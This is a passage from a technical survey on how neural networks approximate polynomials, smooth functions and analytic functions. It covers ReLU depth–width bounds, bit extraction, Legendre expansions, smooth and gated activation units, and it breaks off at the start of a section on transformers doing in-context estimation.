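The two rows for Lemma 6 use N = 32 because N = 16 with ℓ = 1 does not reach the required accuracy. With r = 2, the lemma as stated gives a deeper and wider network than the plain tree built from Lemma 4.2. But its single formula covers every k, which is convenient when k depends on the accuracy. Proposition 4.1 compares poorly here because even its smallest network is far more accurate than 10⁻⁶.

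In one variable, deeper networks are not worth using at an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ unless the layers have to be narrow, because one hidden layer of about 468 units approximates x⁸ to within that error. At ε = 10⁻¹², a single layer would need about 468,000 units, while the network with 47 pieces per layer needs only four layers per squaring, or 12 in total.

### The remaining gap

Counting linear pieces shows that, for small errors, a network of width W and depth L cannot approximate xᵏ on [0,1] with an error much below

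(1 − 1/k) / (4(W + 1)^(2L)).

The exponent of the width is −2L for every degree. Lai and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for analytic functions as a class. For k = 2, the zigzag construction has error 1/(4(W − 1)^(2L)), so the upper and lower bounds agree closely. For higher degrees, the exponents in the upper and lower bounds differ. The table gives the absolute value of each bound's exponent as a multiple of L.

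| Bound for xᵏ, k a power of two | Exponent / L | k = 8 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 4.1 | 1/k | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Lemma 6 as stated, r = 2 | 1/(log₂ k)² | 0.111 | 0.01 |
| Repeated squaring with Lemma 4.2 | 1/log₂ k | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Repeated squaring with zigzags | 2/log₂ k | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound from piece count | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The exponent in Proposition 4.1 is smaller than the lower bound allows by a factor of 2k. The factor of 2 comes from the loose estimate in Lemma 5.1, and the factor of k comes from multiplying in sequence. With repeated squaring and full use of the pieces, the gap falls to a factor of log₂ k, so for small errors the network is about log₂ k times as deep as the piece count requires.

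All the upper bounds in this table multiply the accuracy term by a function of the degree, because each multiplication repeats the folding from the beginning. The digit network of Liang and Srikant avoids this, but replacing its threshold units with steep ramps leaves narrow strips where the output is wrong.

Theorem 2.1 of Lu and colleagues shows how to extend the approximation to the strips. Suppose g approximates f well except on strips no wider than δ, which are far enough apart that at most one of the points x − δ, x and x + δ lies in a strip. At least two of the values g(x − δ), g(x) and g(x + δ) are then close to f(x), so their median is too. A ReLU network can compute the median of three numbers with two layers of at most 14 units. The error increases only by the amount that f can change over a distance δ, and δ can be as small as desired.

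Combining the two results gives a pure ReLU network for xᵏ on [0,1] with a small uniform error. Cutting x off after n binary digits changes xᵏ by at most k/2ⁿ. The network uses n layers for the digits, k − 1 for the multiplications and two for the middle value. For k = 8 and ε = 10⁻⁶, 23 digits are enough, so the depth is 23 + 7 + 2 = 32. The width is about 138, since each of the three copies needs 23 units to store the digits and 23 to multiply. At degree 1,024 the depth is 1,055, compared with 9,207 for the sequential product in the table above, but the ramps need weights above 10⁸.

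Repeated squaring is still much shallower in both cases. The digit-based construction is better when k is fixed and ε becomes very small. One layer can compute several digits, just as it can make several folds, so the depth is roughly log(k/ε)/log W + k if the width grows in proportion to log(1/ε). The first term is about twice the lower bound, and the degree no longer multiplies it.

This works less well with several variables. Lu and colleagues take the middle value once for each variable, which triples the network each time, so d variables require 3ᵈ copies. A monomial of degree 8 in two variables needs nine copies, but a product of eight different variables needs 6,561. The tree is still the better choice for products of many variables, and its depth exceeds the piece-count bound by a factor that grows with log₂ k.

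## From polynomials to smooth and analytic functions, 2017 to 2026

A network can approximate a function f that is not a polynomial by approximating polynomials that are close to f. If f has only a limited number of bounded derivatives, the network uses many polynomials of fixed degree, each on its own small cell. If f is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, one polynomial can cover the whole domain, and its degree grows as the error shrinks.

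### Many cells and a fixed degree

Let f be a function on [0,1]ᵈ whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value. (Here s counts derivatives, not folds.) Yarotsky lays a grid with spacing 1/K over the cube and takes the Taylor polynomial of f of degree s − 1 at every grid point. The network multiplies each polynomial by a blending function, a product of d trapezoids that equals 1 near the grid point and reaches 0 before the next one. The blending functions sum to 1 everywhere, so adding the products gives a weighted average of nearby Taylor polynomials, with error at most a constant times K⁻ˢ.

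An error of ε therefore requires K to be about ε^(−1/s), which means about ε^(−d/s) grid points. Each point needs a fixed number of products with at most d + s − 1 factors, and each product takes about log(1/ε) layers and units. Yarotsky's Theorem 1 thus gives a depth of order log(1/ε) and a number of weights of order

ε^(−d/s) log(1/ε).

With three variables and s = 3, the proof uses 9,261 grid points for an error of 0.01 and 79,507 for an error of 0.001. The higher accuracy adds only about two folds to each multiplication, so almost all of the increase in network size comes from the additional cells.

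For every input, Yarotsky's network computes the polynomials of all the cells, although at most 2ᵈ of them contribute to the output. Lu and colleagues, in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, compute only one. For every N and ℓ, their Theorem 1.1 gives a network with width of order N log N, depth of order ℓ log ℓ and error at most

85(s + 1)ᵈ 8ˢ · N^(−2s/d) ℓ^(−2s/d).

The network first uses a staircase function of each coordinate to find the cell that contains x. It then looks up the derivatives of f at the corner of that cell and computes the Taylor polynomial there with multiplication networks.

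The lookup is the difficult step. There are about N²ℓ² cells, but a network of width N and depth ℓ has only about N²ℓ weights, so each weight has to store information for about ℓ cells. Bit extraction makes this possible by writing every derivative value in binary, cut off at the required accuracy. Each cell has a single 0 or 1 at each digit position, and one weight can hold the digits at a given position for many cells. For example, the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 of four cells become the weight 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875.

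To read the digits back, the network repeatedly doubles the number and subtracts 1 whenever the result is at least 1. Starting from 0.6875, it gets 1.375 (digit 1), then 0.75 (digit 0), then 1.5 (digit 1) and then 1 (digit 1). The doubled number is always at least 1 or at most 7/8, so a ramp that rises between these two values finds each digit exactly. Reading ℓ digits takes a number of layers proportional to ℓ. The network repeats the lookup for every digit position, which accounts for the logarithms in the width and depth. The staircase jumps between cells, so the output is wrong in narrow strips. Taking the median of shifted copies corrects these errors.

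The constants are so large that the theorem is useful only for the rate. For one variable and s = 2, the smallest width is 1,836, and at that width the theorem requires about 272,000 layers to guarantee an error of 10⁻⁶. A network with one hidden layer of 354 units achieves the same error by joining points on the graph of f with straight segments. The theorem's network has fewer parameters than a one-layer network built this way only for errors below about 10⁻⁴⁴.

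### Why the number of cells limits the rate

Exact multiplication would not change the exponents in these rates, because the error K⁻ˢ comes from cutting off the Taylor series. Raising the degree would not improve them either if f has no further derivatives.

A counting argument extends this to every ReLU network. If the cube is divided into Kᵈ cells and each cell contains a smooth bump, pointing up or down, of height a small constant times K⁻ˢ, then every choice of directions gives a function whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1. A network whose error is smaller than the height of the bumps must have the correct sign at the centre of every cell. So an architecture that can approximate all of these functions to this accuracy must be able to produce all 2^(Kᵈ) sign patterns at the Kᵈ centres by changing only its weights.

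The largest number of points at which an architecture can produce every sign pattern is its VC-dimension. For ReLU networks of width N and depth ℓ, it is at most of order N²ℓ² log(Nℓ). Kᵈ cannot exceed this, so Lu and colleagues conclude that the worst-case error is at least a constant times

(N²ℓ² log(Nℓ))^(−s/d).

This matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth, but this does not help because folding produces many copies of the same pattern, which the network cannot adjust independently.

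The argument assumes a single architecture for all functions. Yarotsky also lets the architecture depend on the function, and proves that some functions with s bounded derivatives still need a number of units that grows at least about as fast as ε^(−d/(9s)) along some sequence of errors ε tending to 0. A size that grows only like a power of log(1/ε), which is enough for polynomials, is therefore not enough for all such functions.

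### Weights that depend discontinuously on the target

Ignoring constants and logarithms, Lu and colleagues' rate means that ε^(−d/(2s)) parameters are enough at constant width. This is the square root of Yarotsky's count. For ten variables, s = 2 and ε = 0.01, the count falls from ten billion to 100,000.

This saving is possible only if the weights do not depend continuously on f. The only weights in Yarotsky's network that depend on f are its Taylor coefficients, which change only slightly when f does. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any approximation method whose parameters depend continuously on f needs at least a constant times ε^(−d/s) of them. To see why, let the height of each bump vary between its maximum and minus its maximum, and consider all combinations in which at least one bump has full height, positive or negative. These form a sphere of dimension Kᵈ − 1.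 By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from this sphere to fewer than Kᵈ real numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. A network with fewer than Kᵈ weights, all depending continuously on f, would therefore have the same weights for some function f and for −f. Its output cannot be close to both, because they differ by twice the full height at the centre of some cell.

Bit extraction avoids this bound because its weights do not depend continuously on f. If a derivative of f increases from just below 1/2 to just above it, its binary form changes from 0.0111… to 0.1000…, so all its digits change. Each digit is stored in a weight that also holds digits from other cells, so a small change in f can make many weights jump. Lu and colleagues note that the theorem concerns the worst case, and that many functions that arise in practice might still allow a continuous choice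 of weights at the faster rate. They leave this question open.

The bound also doesn't apply when the connections between units can depend on the function f being approximated. For f of one variable with slope at most 1, Yarotsky builds a network with four hidden layers and on the order of 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) weights, slightly fewer than the 1/ε that continuous methods need. The network stores a small collection of zigzag patterns once and connects each interval to the pattern that fits f best there.

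### One polynomial whose degree grows

For an analytic function, we can keep increasing the degree, and each increase reduces the error by a constant factor that depends on how far f extends into the complex plane. In one variable, take an ellipse with foci −1 and 1, and let ρ be the sum of its two semi-axes. If f extends to a bounded analytic function inside the ellipse, then some polynomial of degree k approximates f on [−1,1] with an error of order ρ⁻ᵏ.

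The function 1/(2 − x) is infinite at x = 2, which gives ρ ≈ 3.73, so degree 11 is enough for an error of about 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is smooth on [−1,1] but infinite at the complex points ±i/5, which gives ρ ≈ 1.22, so the degree has to be about 70 for the same error.

Its Taylor series at 0 converges only for |x| < 1/5, so no single Taylor polynomial works on all of [−1,1]. Researchers therefore use Legendre or Chebyshev polynomials, which suit the whole interval. The Legendre polynomials are orthogonal on [−1,1], meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero there. The coefficients of f's Legendre expansion shrink about as fast as ρ⁻ᵏ, and Lai and colleagues use the fact that the sum of their absolute values is bounded.

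Computing a Legendre polynomial from powers of x has the same drawback as computing a Chebyshev polynomial that way, because the coefficients are large even though the polynomial's values are small. If the Legendre polynomial of degree k is scaled to have an average square of 1, the absolute values of its coefficients sum to at most 4ᵏ, and the sum actually grows as about 2.41ᵏ. With the bound 4ᵏ, every multiplication needs k additional folds.

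Computing the Legendre polynomial of degree 70 to within 10⁻⁶ requires approximating the powers of x to within about 10⁻³³, or 10⁻⁴⁸ if one uses the bound 4ᵏ. Such a network exists in theory, but 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, so a computer using it could not evaluate the network accurately.

### Computing the expansion

Lai and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy. One of their constructions computes all the powers of x up to k together, in a tree with about log₂ k rounds. A single set of weighted sums then turns the powers into all the Legendre polynomials up to degree k. For every N and ℓ above a modest threshold, the width is at most 20kN + 2, the depth is 5⌈log₂ k⌉²ℓ and the error is at most

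(15/2) · 16ᵏ · N^(−5ℓ).

The factor 16ᵏ combines the coefficient sum 4ᵏ with a loose bound on the other errors. The expansion needs only a degree k proportional to ℓ ln N, so if the constant of proportionality is small enough, 16ᵏ is much smaller than N^(5ℓ) and the error bound keeps its form.

With d variables, each term of the expansion is a product of d Legendre polynomials, one per variable. The network computes the one-variable polynomials, multiplies them with a tree, and adds the products to a running total in batches.

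Numerical analysts usually avoid powers of x by using identities between the polynomials themselves. For Chebyshev polynomials,

T_(a+b) = 2 T_a T_b − T_(a−b), for a ≥ b.

If a and b are equal or differ by 1, the last term is 1 or x, both of which a network computes exactly. Each round of multiplications therefore doubles the available degree. Suppose that every multiplication has error at most δ and the network clips each result to [−1,1]. Then a round turns an error of e into at most 4e + 2δ, and after r rounds the error is at most (2/3)(4ʳ − 1)δ. For T₇₀, which takes seven rounds, this is about 11,000δ, so the network loses about four decimal digits, compared with about 27 if it computes T₇₀ from powers of x. For an analytic function, the coefficients of the Chebyshev expansion also shrink like ρ⁻ᵏ, so summing the terms does not reintroduce the large loss of accuracy.

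### Results for analytic functions

Lai and colleagues compare their results with two earlier ones. E and Wang (2018) used Taylor polynomials and constant-width networks to obtain an error of exp(−cL^(1/(2d))) at depth L. Their proof requires the power series of f to converge absolutely on the whole domain, which excludes 1/(1 + 25x²). Opschoor, Schwab and Zech (2022) removed this condition by using Legendre polynomials. Their networks have an error of exp(−cL), a depth of order L up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of L^(d+1) parameters.

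Theorem 1 of Lai and colleagues covers the cases in between. Its width is proportional to N and its depth to ℓ, and N must be at least slightly larger than ℓ^κ, where κ is a number between 0 and d. (There is also a very generous upper limit on N, and for κ = d the depth has an extra factor of (log ℓ)².) The error is then at most a constant times

N^(−cℓ^τ),

where

- τ = (κ + 1)/(d + 2) if κ ≤ 1/(d + 1);
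- τ = κ if κ is between 1/(d + 1) and 1/d;
- τ = (κ + 1)/(d + 1) if κ ≥ 1/d.

The last formula follows from counting the terms in the expansion and the layers each one needs. For an error of N⁻ᵐ, the expansion needs a degree of about m ln N, and therefore about mᵈ terms, ignoring powers of ln N. Each term takes about m layers, so width times depth must be about m^(d+1), however many terms the network computes at a time. With width ℓ^κ and depth ℓ, this gives ℓ^(κ+1) ≈ m^(d+1), so m ≈ ℓ^((κ+1)/(d+1)).

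Narrower networks do worse because they have to store the values of about m one-variable Legendre polynomials. A width of ℓ^κ therefore limits m to about ℓ^κ, which gives τ = κ. For even narrower networks, recomputing the Legendre polynomials for every term works better. This takes about m² layers per term instead of m and leads to the first formula.

The table gives τ for one and three variables.

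| Width, up to a slightly larger power | τ for d = 1 | τ for d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| constant | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| √ℓ | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| ℓ | 1 | 1/2 |
| ℓ² | 1 | 3/4 |
| ℓ³ | 1 | 1 |

At constant width, doubling the number of correct digits takes 8 times the depth for one variable and 32 times the depth for three. When τ = 1, doubling the depth is enough if the width grows with it. The width must be just above ℓ for one variable and just above ℓ³ for three, because with three variables the network computes about ℓ³ terms in parallel.

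At constant width, the exponent 1/(d + 2) is better than E and Wang's 1/(2d) only for d > 2, and it is worse for d = 1. The Horner scheme does at least as well as both. It evaluates a polynomial of degree k with about kᵈ multiplications in sequence. The coefficients are at most exponential in k, so each multiplication needs only a number of layers proportional to k. The depth L is therefore of order k^(d+1), and the error is exp(−cL^(1/(d+1))), which is exp(−cL^(1/2)) for one variable and exp(−cL^(1/4)) for three. Lai and colleagues name τ = (κ + 1)/(d + 1) for all κ as a goal for future work, and the Horner scheme already reaches it at constant width.

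### Depth against width

For functions with s bounded derivatives, the width parameter N and the depth parameter ℓ enter the error N^(−2s/d) ℓ^(−2s/d) in the same way, because increasing either lets the network store the coefficients of more cells. An analytic function needs only about (ln(1/ε))ᵈ coefficients, but the network has to multiply very accurately. At fixed width, each layer added to a multiplication network divides its error by a constant factor, whereas widening the layers only makes that factor larger.

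This explains why the number of correct digits in the bound for analytic functions is proportional to ℓ^τ ln N, with depth entering as a power and width as a logarithm. Once τ reaches 1, squaring the width has the same effect as doubling the depth. Below that point, widening the network helps more than the factor ln N accounts for, because it also increases τ.

Theorem 2 of Lai and colleagues gives a lower bound. For any width N and depth L, some function in their class has an error of at least

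c · N^(−2L).

The error therefore cannot be of the form exp(−cNL), in which width and depth would again play equal roles. It falls only as a power of the width at constant depth, but faster than any power of the depth at constant width.

The proof extends the argument for x² to d variables. A ReLU network divides the cube into at most a constant times N^(dL) regions, so one of them has a volume of at least about N^(−dL) and must contain two points at a distance of about N^(−L). A strongly convex function then differs from the linear piece by about the square of that distance. (The paper's example of such a function, the product of the (xᵢ + 2)², is not convex for d ≥ 2. A multiple of x₁² + … + x_d² works instead.)

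The upper and lower bounds nearly match at κ = d, but the gap is large for narrower networks. In three variables at constant width, the lower bound allows an error as small as exp(−cL), while the Horner scheme achieves exp(−cL^(1/4)). The sign-pattern argument narrows this gap. Polynomials of degree below K in each variable can produce every sign pattern on a suitable grid of Kᵈ points, and scaling them down by a factor exponential in K brings them into the class. A network of constant width has a VC-dimension of order at most L² log L, so ln(1/ε) can grow no faster than (L² log L)^(1/d). In three variables, the best exponent of L in ln(1/ε) is therefore between 1/4 and 2/3.

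### Learning an analytic function from examples

Lai and colleagues also consider how well a network can estimate an unknown analytic function from n noisy examples. They analyse the network that fits the examples best in the least-squares sense, without asking how to find it. Approximating f to within about 1/√n is accurate enough, since noise then dominates, and this requires a constant width and a depth of order (log n)^(d+3). The expected squared error is at most of order

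(log n)^(2d+9) log log n / n,

while the minimax rate, the best that any estimator can guarantee over the whole class, is (log n)ᵈ/n. For functions with only s bounded derivatives, the typical rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which is much slower when d is large compared with s.

Lai and colleagues call their rate nearly optimal, and it is optimal up to powers of log n, but those powers are large. In one variable, (ln n)¹¹ ln ln n / n falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10¹⁸, so the bound gives no guarantee for realistic numbers of examples.

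## Other activation functions: exact polynomials and networks of fixed size

A ReLU network has to grow as the error shrinks because its output is piecewise linear. Curved activation functions remove this restriction. Some represent polynomials exactly, and others let a network of fixed size approximate them to any accuracy if its weights can grow.

### Powers of ReLU

A squared ReLU unit outputs ReLU(x)², which is x² for positive x and 0 otherwise. Two of them give the square exactly, on the whole real line:

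x² = ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)².

Four units compute a product exactly because xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²), as Hon and Yang note in *Simultaneous Neural Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*. A tree of these products multiplies eight variables in three layers of at most 16 units, with no weight above 1. The ReLU tree with one fold per layer needs 36 layers of 24 units to approximate the same product to within 10⁻⁶.

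Li, Tang and Yu (2019), in *PowerNet*, use units that output ReLU(x)ˢ for a whole number s ≥ 2. A pair of these units gives a shifted power (x + b)ˢ, and s different shifts plus a constant are enough to build every polynomial of degree at most s in one variable. One hidden layer of 2s units therefore represents all of them. For s = 2 and the shifts 1 and −1,

x = ¼(x + 1)² − ¼(x − 1)² and x² = ½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² − 1.

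With n hidden layers, these networks can represent polynomials of degree up to sⁿ but no higher, because each layer multiplies the degree of the pieces by at most s. For s = 2, Li and colleagues had already shown that the number of nonzero weights need only grow in proportion to the degree. No slower growth is possible, since a polynomial of degree k in one variable has k + 1 coefficients to choose.

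Finding the output weights requires solving s linear equations, and rounding errors in the solution grow geometrically with s. To limit these errors, Li and colleagues use numerically optimised shifts up to s = 6 and the Chebyshev points cos(jπ/(s − 1)) for larger s.

He, Mao and Xu (2023), in *Expressivity and Approximation Properties of Deep Neural Networks with ReLU^k Activation*, treat several variables and bound the weights. Let K = sᴸ. They represent every polynomial of degree at most K in d variables with L hidden layers of width 2(K + 1)ᵈ. The proof writes each monomial as a combination of Kth powers of simple sums, such as (x + 2y − 1)ᴷ. The first layer forms the sums, each layer raises its input to the power s, and the output layer combines the results. If B is the limit on the hidden weights, the output weights are at most

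B^(−s(K−1)/(s−1)) · (K/2 + 1)^(2(d+1)+K)

times the sum of the absolute values of the polynomial's coefficients. For degree 8 in one variable with s = 2, this factor is about 2.4 × 10⁸ when B = 1 and about 15,000 when B = 2. Raising B does not make the sum easier to evaluate, however. It enlarges the outputs of the units by the same factor, so the terms that have to cancel are as large as before.

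This layout suits a polynomial with many monomials, but for a single product of eight variables it would need a width of 2 × 9⁸, or about 86 million units.

### Smooth units and finite differences

Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), and GELU, xΦ(x), are smoothed versions of ReLU, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A network of softplus or GELU units cannot equal x² on an interval. Both functions are analytic, so the network would then equal x² on the whole line, which is impossible because its output grows at most linearly.

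They can approximate x² with very few units, by the finite difference that Mhaskar's theorem relies on. For an activation function σ and a point b where σ″(b) ≠ 0, let

S(x) = [σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) − 2σ(b)] / (h²σ″(b)).

In the Taylor series around b, the constant terms cancel and so do all the odd powers of hx. The second-order terms add up to x², and what remains is an error of at most

h²x⁴ M / (12|σ″(b)|),

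where M is the largest absolute value of the fourth derivative of σ. The term 2σ(b) is a constant, so the network needs only two units, but their output weights, 1/(h²σ″(b)), grow in proportion to 1/ε.

For softplus at b = 0, σ″(0) = 1/4 and the error in approximating x² on [−1,1] is at most h²/24. With h = 0.1 and x = 0.3, the output is 0.0899966 (the exact value is 0.09), and the output weights are 400. Reducing the error to 10⁻⁶ on the whole interval requires h ≈ 0.005 and output weights of about 167,000.

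Rounding limits how small h can usefully be. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, so a computer stores softplus values near 0.69 in steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With h = 0.001 and x = 0.3, the numerator of S is only 2.25 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than one step. Dividing by h²/4 turns one step into about 0.24, so the closest the computer can get to x² = 0.09 is 0.

The best h balances the approximation error of h²/24 against a rounding error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷/h². This gives h ≈ 0.05 and a total error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁸ in double precision. The two-unit network loses about half the available digits. The ReLU squaring network keeps nearly all of them, because its sum scales down the later sawtooths faster than their rounding errors grow.

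More units reduce the loss. If S₁ uses step h and S₂ uses step 2h, then (4S₁ − S₂)/3 cancels the error of order h² and leaves an error of order h⁴. With four units, the weights then need to grow only like ε^(−1/2).

Smaller weights are also possible with more layers. For GELU, a network can carry a number forward exactly, because Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1 and so

GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x.

A layer of two units can therefore multiply a number by any constant. Squaring to within 10⁻⁶ with GELU units at b = 0 requires output weights of about 209,000. If no weight may exceed 4, nine hidden layers of two units can multiply by this factor, since 4⁹ = 262,144. The ReLU squaring network with the same weight limit also needs nine hidden layers for this accuracy. So a fixed size is possible only because the weights may grow without limit.

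Smooth units can also match a function's derivatives. The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists, so the network cannot approximate the second derivative of x². Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations*, bound the errors of a GELU network and of its derivatives up to any chosen order. They square a number with two units and multiply two numbers with at most four. Their proof allows output weights of order 1/ε² for squaring. On a bounded interval, weights of order 1/ε are enough, because the third derivative of GELU is zero at 0.

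To multiply k numbers they use a tree with depth of order log k, independent of ε. If the domain and the number of derivatives are fixed, the logarithm of the network's largest weight is at most of order (log(1/ε) + k²) log k. They clip the inputs first so that the network and its derivatives stay bounded outside the domain.

### One hidden layer or several

Finite differences also give a product of k variables with a single hidden layer. For every choice of signs s₁, …, s_k, each 1 or −1, take one unit with the weights hs₁, …, hs_k and the bias b. Then

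x₁x₂⋯x_k ≈ 1/(2ᵏhᵏσ⁽ᵏ⁾(b)) · Σ s₁⋯s_k σ(b + h(s₁x₁ + … + s_kx_k)),

where σ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the kth derivative and the sum runs over all 2ᵏ sign choices. The signs cancel every monomial in which some variable has an even exponent, including 0. The lowest one left is x₁⋯x_k itself, and the next have degree k + 2, so the error is of order h². The output weights grow like ε^(−k/2).

Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, prove that 2ᵏ units are also necessary if the network has one hidden layer and its size must stay fixed as ε tends to 0. The weights may change with ε. The theorem assumes that the activation function's Taylor coefficients are nonzero up to degree 2k. The smallest such network for the product then has exactly 2ᵏ units, and with fewer units there is some accuracy that no choice of weights can reach.

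The theorem does not give the accuracy at which its lower bound takes effect, and that accuracy can be very fine. On the cube [−1/2, 1/2]²⁰, for example, the product of the 20 variables has absolute value at most 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶, so the constant 0 approximates it to within 10⁻⁶ with no hidden units. The theorem still requires 1,048,576 units in one hidden layer for arbitrary accuracy on this cube, but it does not rule out much smaller networks at moderate accuracy.

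The lower bound comes from counting dimensions. Differentiating x₁⋯x_k with respect to each subset of its variables gives 2ᵏ different monomials, which are linearly independent. Differentiating a unit with respect to the same subsets replaces σ by one of its derivatives and multiplies it by a product of the unit's weights. Each unit therefore gives one list of 2ᵏ products, one per subset, and m lists are too few if m is less than 2ᵏ. If we know only that the kth Taylor coefficient of σ is nonzero, the bound weakens to the largest binomial coefficient C(k, j), which is 70 instead of 256 for k = 8.

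Deeper networks need far fewer units. Rolnick and Tegmark give an upper bound of 4k units for the product of k variables, using a tree. They also consider intermediate depths, where each layer multiplies its inputs in groups. For 16 variables, one hidden layer needs 65,536 units, two hidden layers that multiply groups of four need 64 + 16 = 80, and four layers that multiply pairs need 60. Adding the second layer therefore gives nearly all of the saving. They conjecture that this grouping is close to optimal for each depth. The difference is smaller for xᵏ, where one hidden layer needs k + 1 units and a deep network needs at most 7⌈log₂ k⌉.

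De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021), in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks*, work out similar constructions for the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. All its even derivatives vanish at 0, so finite differences there give only odd powers. They obtain the even powers from identities such as

x² = [(x + a)³ − (x − a)³ − 2a³] / (6a).

For odd s, one hidden layer of 3(s + 1)/2 units approximates all the powers x, x², …, xˢ at once, with weights that grow like ε^(−s/2) as the error ε shrinks. Expanding around another point would give the even powers directly, but this requires explicit lower bounds on every derivative at that point, which the paper does not have.

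For a product of eight variables, their network with one hidden layer has 96,525 units, because it computes every monomial of degree eight. Ignoring constants, its weights are of order 10²⁴ for an error of 10⁻⁶, which is far too large for double-precision arithmetic. Their tree-shaped network has three hidden layers of at most 24 units each. They state that its weights grow like ε^(−1/2) for an error of ε, but the finite difference in their proof needs weights of order 1/ε.

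Tanh networks with two hidden layers can provably approximate analytic functions with an error that falls exponentially with the width, whereas the ReLU networks of the previous section need increasing depth.

### Units that multiply

A gated linear unit, or GLU, computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies an activation function g to one of them and multiplies the result by the other. Dauphin and colleagues introduced it with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) as g. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other choices of g in the feed-forward layers of transformers. The layer is called ReGLU when g is ReLU, GEGLU when g is GELU, and SwiGLU when g is Swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A layer without g is called bilinear.

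A single bilinear unit gives xy exactly. ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU need two units, because all three activation functions satisfy g(x) − g(−x) = x, and therefore

g(x)·y − g(−x)·y = xy.

The weights are 1 or −1, and the formula holds for all x and y. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) uses the case y = x, for ReGLU and SwiGLU, to improve a transformer's estimate of squared distances. The formula does not hold for the original GLU, because the sigmoid satisfies g(x) − g(−x) = tanh(x/2) rather than x, so GLU again needs a small step h, with weights of order ε^(−1/2).

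The table compares networks for the product of k variables in [−1,1], where k is a power of two. All of them use a tree except the smooth network with one hidden layer. The fifth column gives depth × width for k = 8 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Unit | Result | Size as ε falls | Size as k grows | k = 8 | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | approximate | depth grows like log(1/ε) | depth of order log k · log(k/ε), width 3k | 36 × 24 | at most 4 |
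| ReLU squared | exact | fixed | depth log₂ k, width 2k | 3 × 16 | 1 |
| Smooth, tree | approximate | fixed | depth log₂ k, width 2k | 3 × 16 | of order k/ε |
| Smooth, one layer | approximate | fixed | width 2ᵏ | 1 × 256 | of order ε^(−k/2) |
| ReGLU, GEGLU, SwiGLU | exact | fixed | depth log₂ k, width k | 3 × 8 | 1 |

Networks that multiply exactly can produce very large outputs for inputs outside the intended domain. For example, squaring 1.1 ten times in a row gives 1.1¹⁰²⁴, which is about 10⁴². The output of a ReLU or GELU network, by contrast, grows at most linearly with its input.

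Gated units are now common in language models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all use SwiGLU. Gated units became popular because of experiments, not approximation theory. Shazeer trained transformers that differed only in the feed-forward layer, with the gated layers narrowed by a third to keep the parameter count equal. The held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. The bilinear layer has no activation function but still did better than ReLU, which suggests that the product itself helps. GELU, which needs large weights to multiply accurately, did no better than ReLU.

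Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood and looks for them in how gating affects training. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) studies transformers with bilinear layers.

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, proposes an explanation from approximation theory. One hidden layer of ReGLU units is piecewise quadratic, while a ReLU layer is piecewise linear. With n units, the error for a smooth function is therefore of order n⁻³ for ReGLU, compared with n⁻² for ReLU. The number of parameters P is proportional to n, so doubling P should divide the error by eight for ReGLU and by four for ReLU.

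Queiruga tested this by fitting 1/(1 + cos²(πx)) on [−1,1] with up to 50 units, using Newton's method in double precision. The root-mean-square error fell like P^(−2.18) for ReLU and P^(−3.12) for the gated layer. Multiplying three weighted sums in each unit instead of two gave an exponent of about −3.5, short of the predicted −4.

The gated layer's advantage was smaller with more variables. For sin(4x)sin(4y), the exponents were −0.91 for ReLU and −1.55 for the gated layer. On airfoil noise measurements with five inputs, they were −0.25 and −0.39, and on California house prices with eight inputs, both were −0.09. Queiruga cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models, since faster rates require a smooth target and the functions a language model has to compute may not be smooth enough.

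## The first transformer constructions for in-context estimation, 2023 to 2025

The bounds for polynomials apply directly to the feed-forward layers of a transformer. Since 2022, researchers have constructed transformers that compute many standard statistical estimators in context. Most of their proofs follow the same four steps:

1. Choose a classical estimator with a known statistical error, such as least squares or a weighted average of nearby examples.
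2. Write the estimator in terms of sums over the examples, and choose attention weights that compute these sums.
3. Compute or approximate any function that has to be applied to each example separately, usually with the feed-forward layers.
4. Add up the errors and show that the total is no larger than the estimator's own statistical error.

The third step uses polynomial approximation bounds. However, attention can also multiply numbers, and some constructions use it to compute all their products. Their feed-forward layers then only need to compute piecewise linear functions, which ReLU units do exactly.

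The size of the construction matters because, in practice, a transformer has to learn its weights from many training prompts, each based on a different function. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a general bound in which training adds an error of order √(LP/t), up to logarithms, for a transformer with L layers and P parameters trained on t prompts. A construction with fewer parameters therefore needs fewer training prompts.

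### One gradient step per attention layer

An attention layer with one head changes row zᵢ of the prompt to

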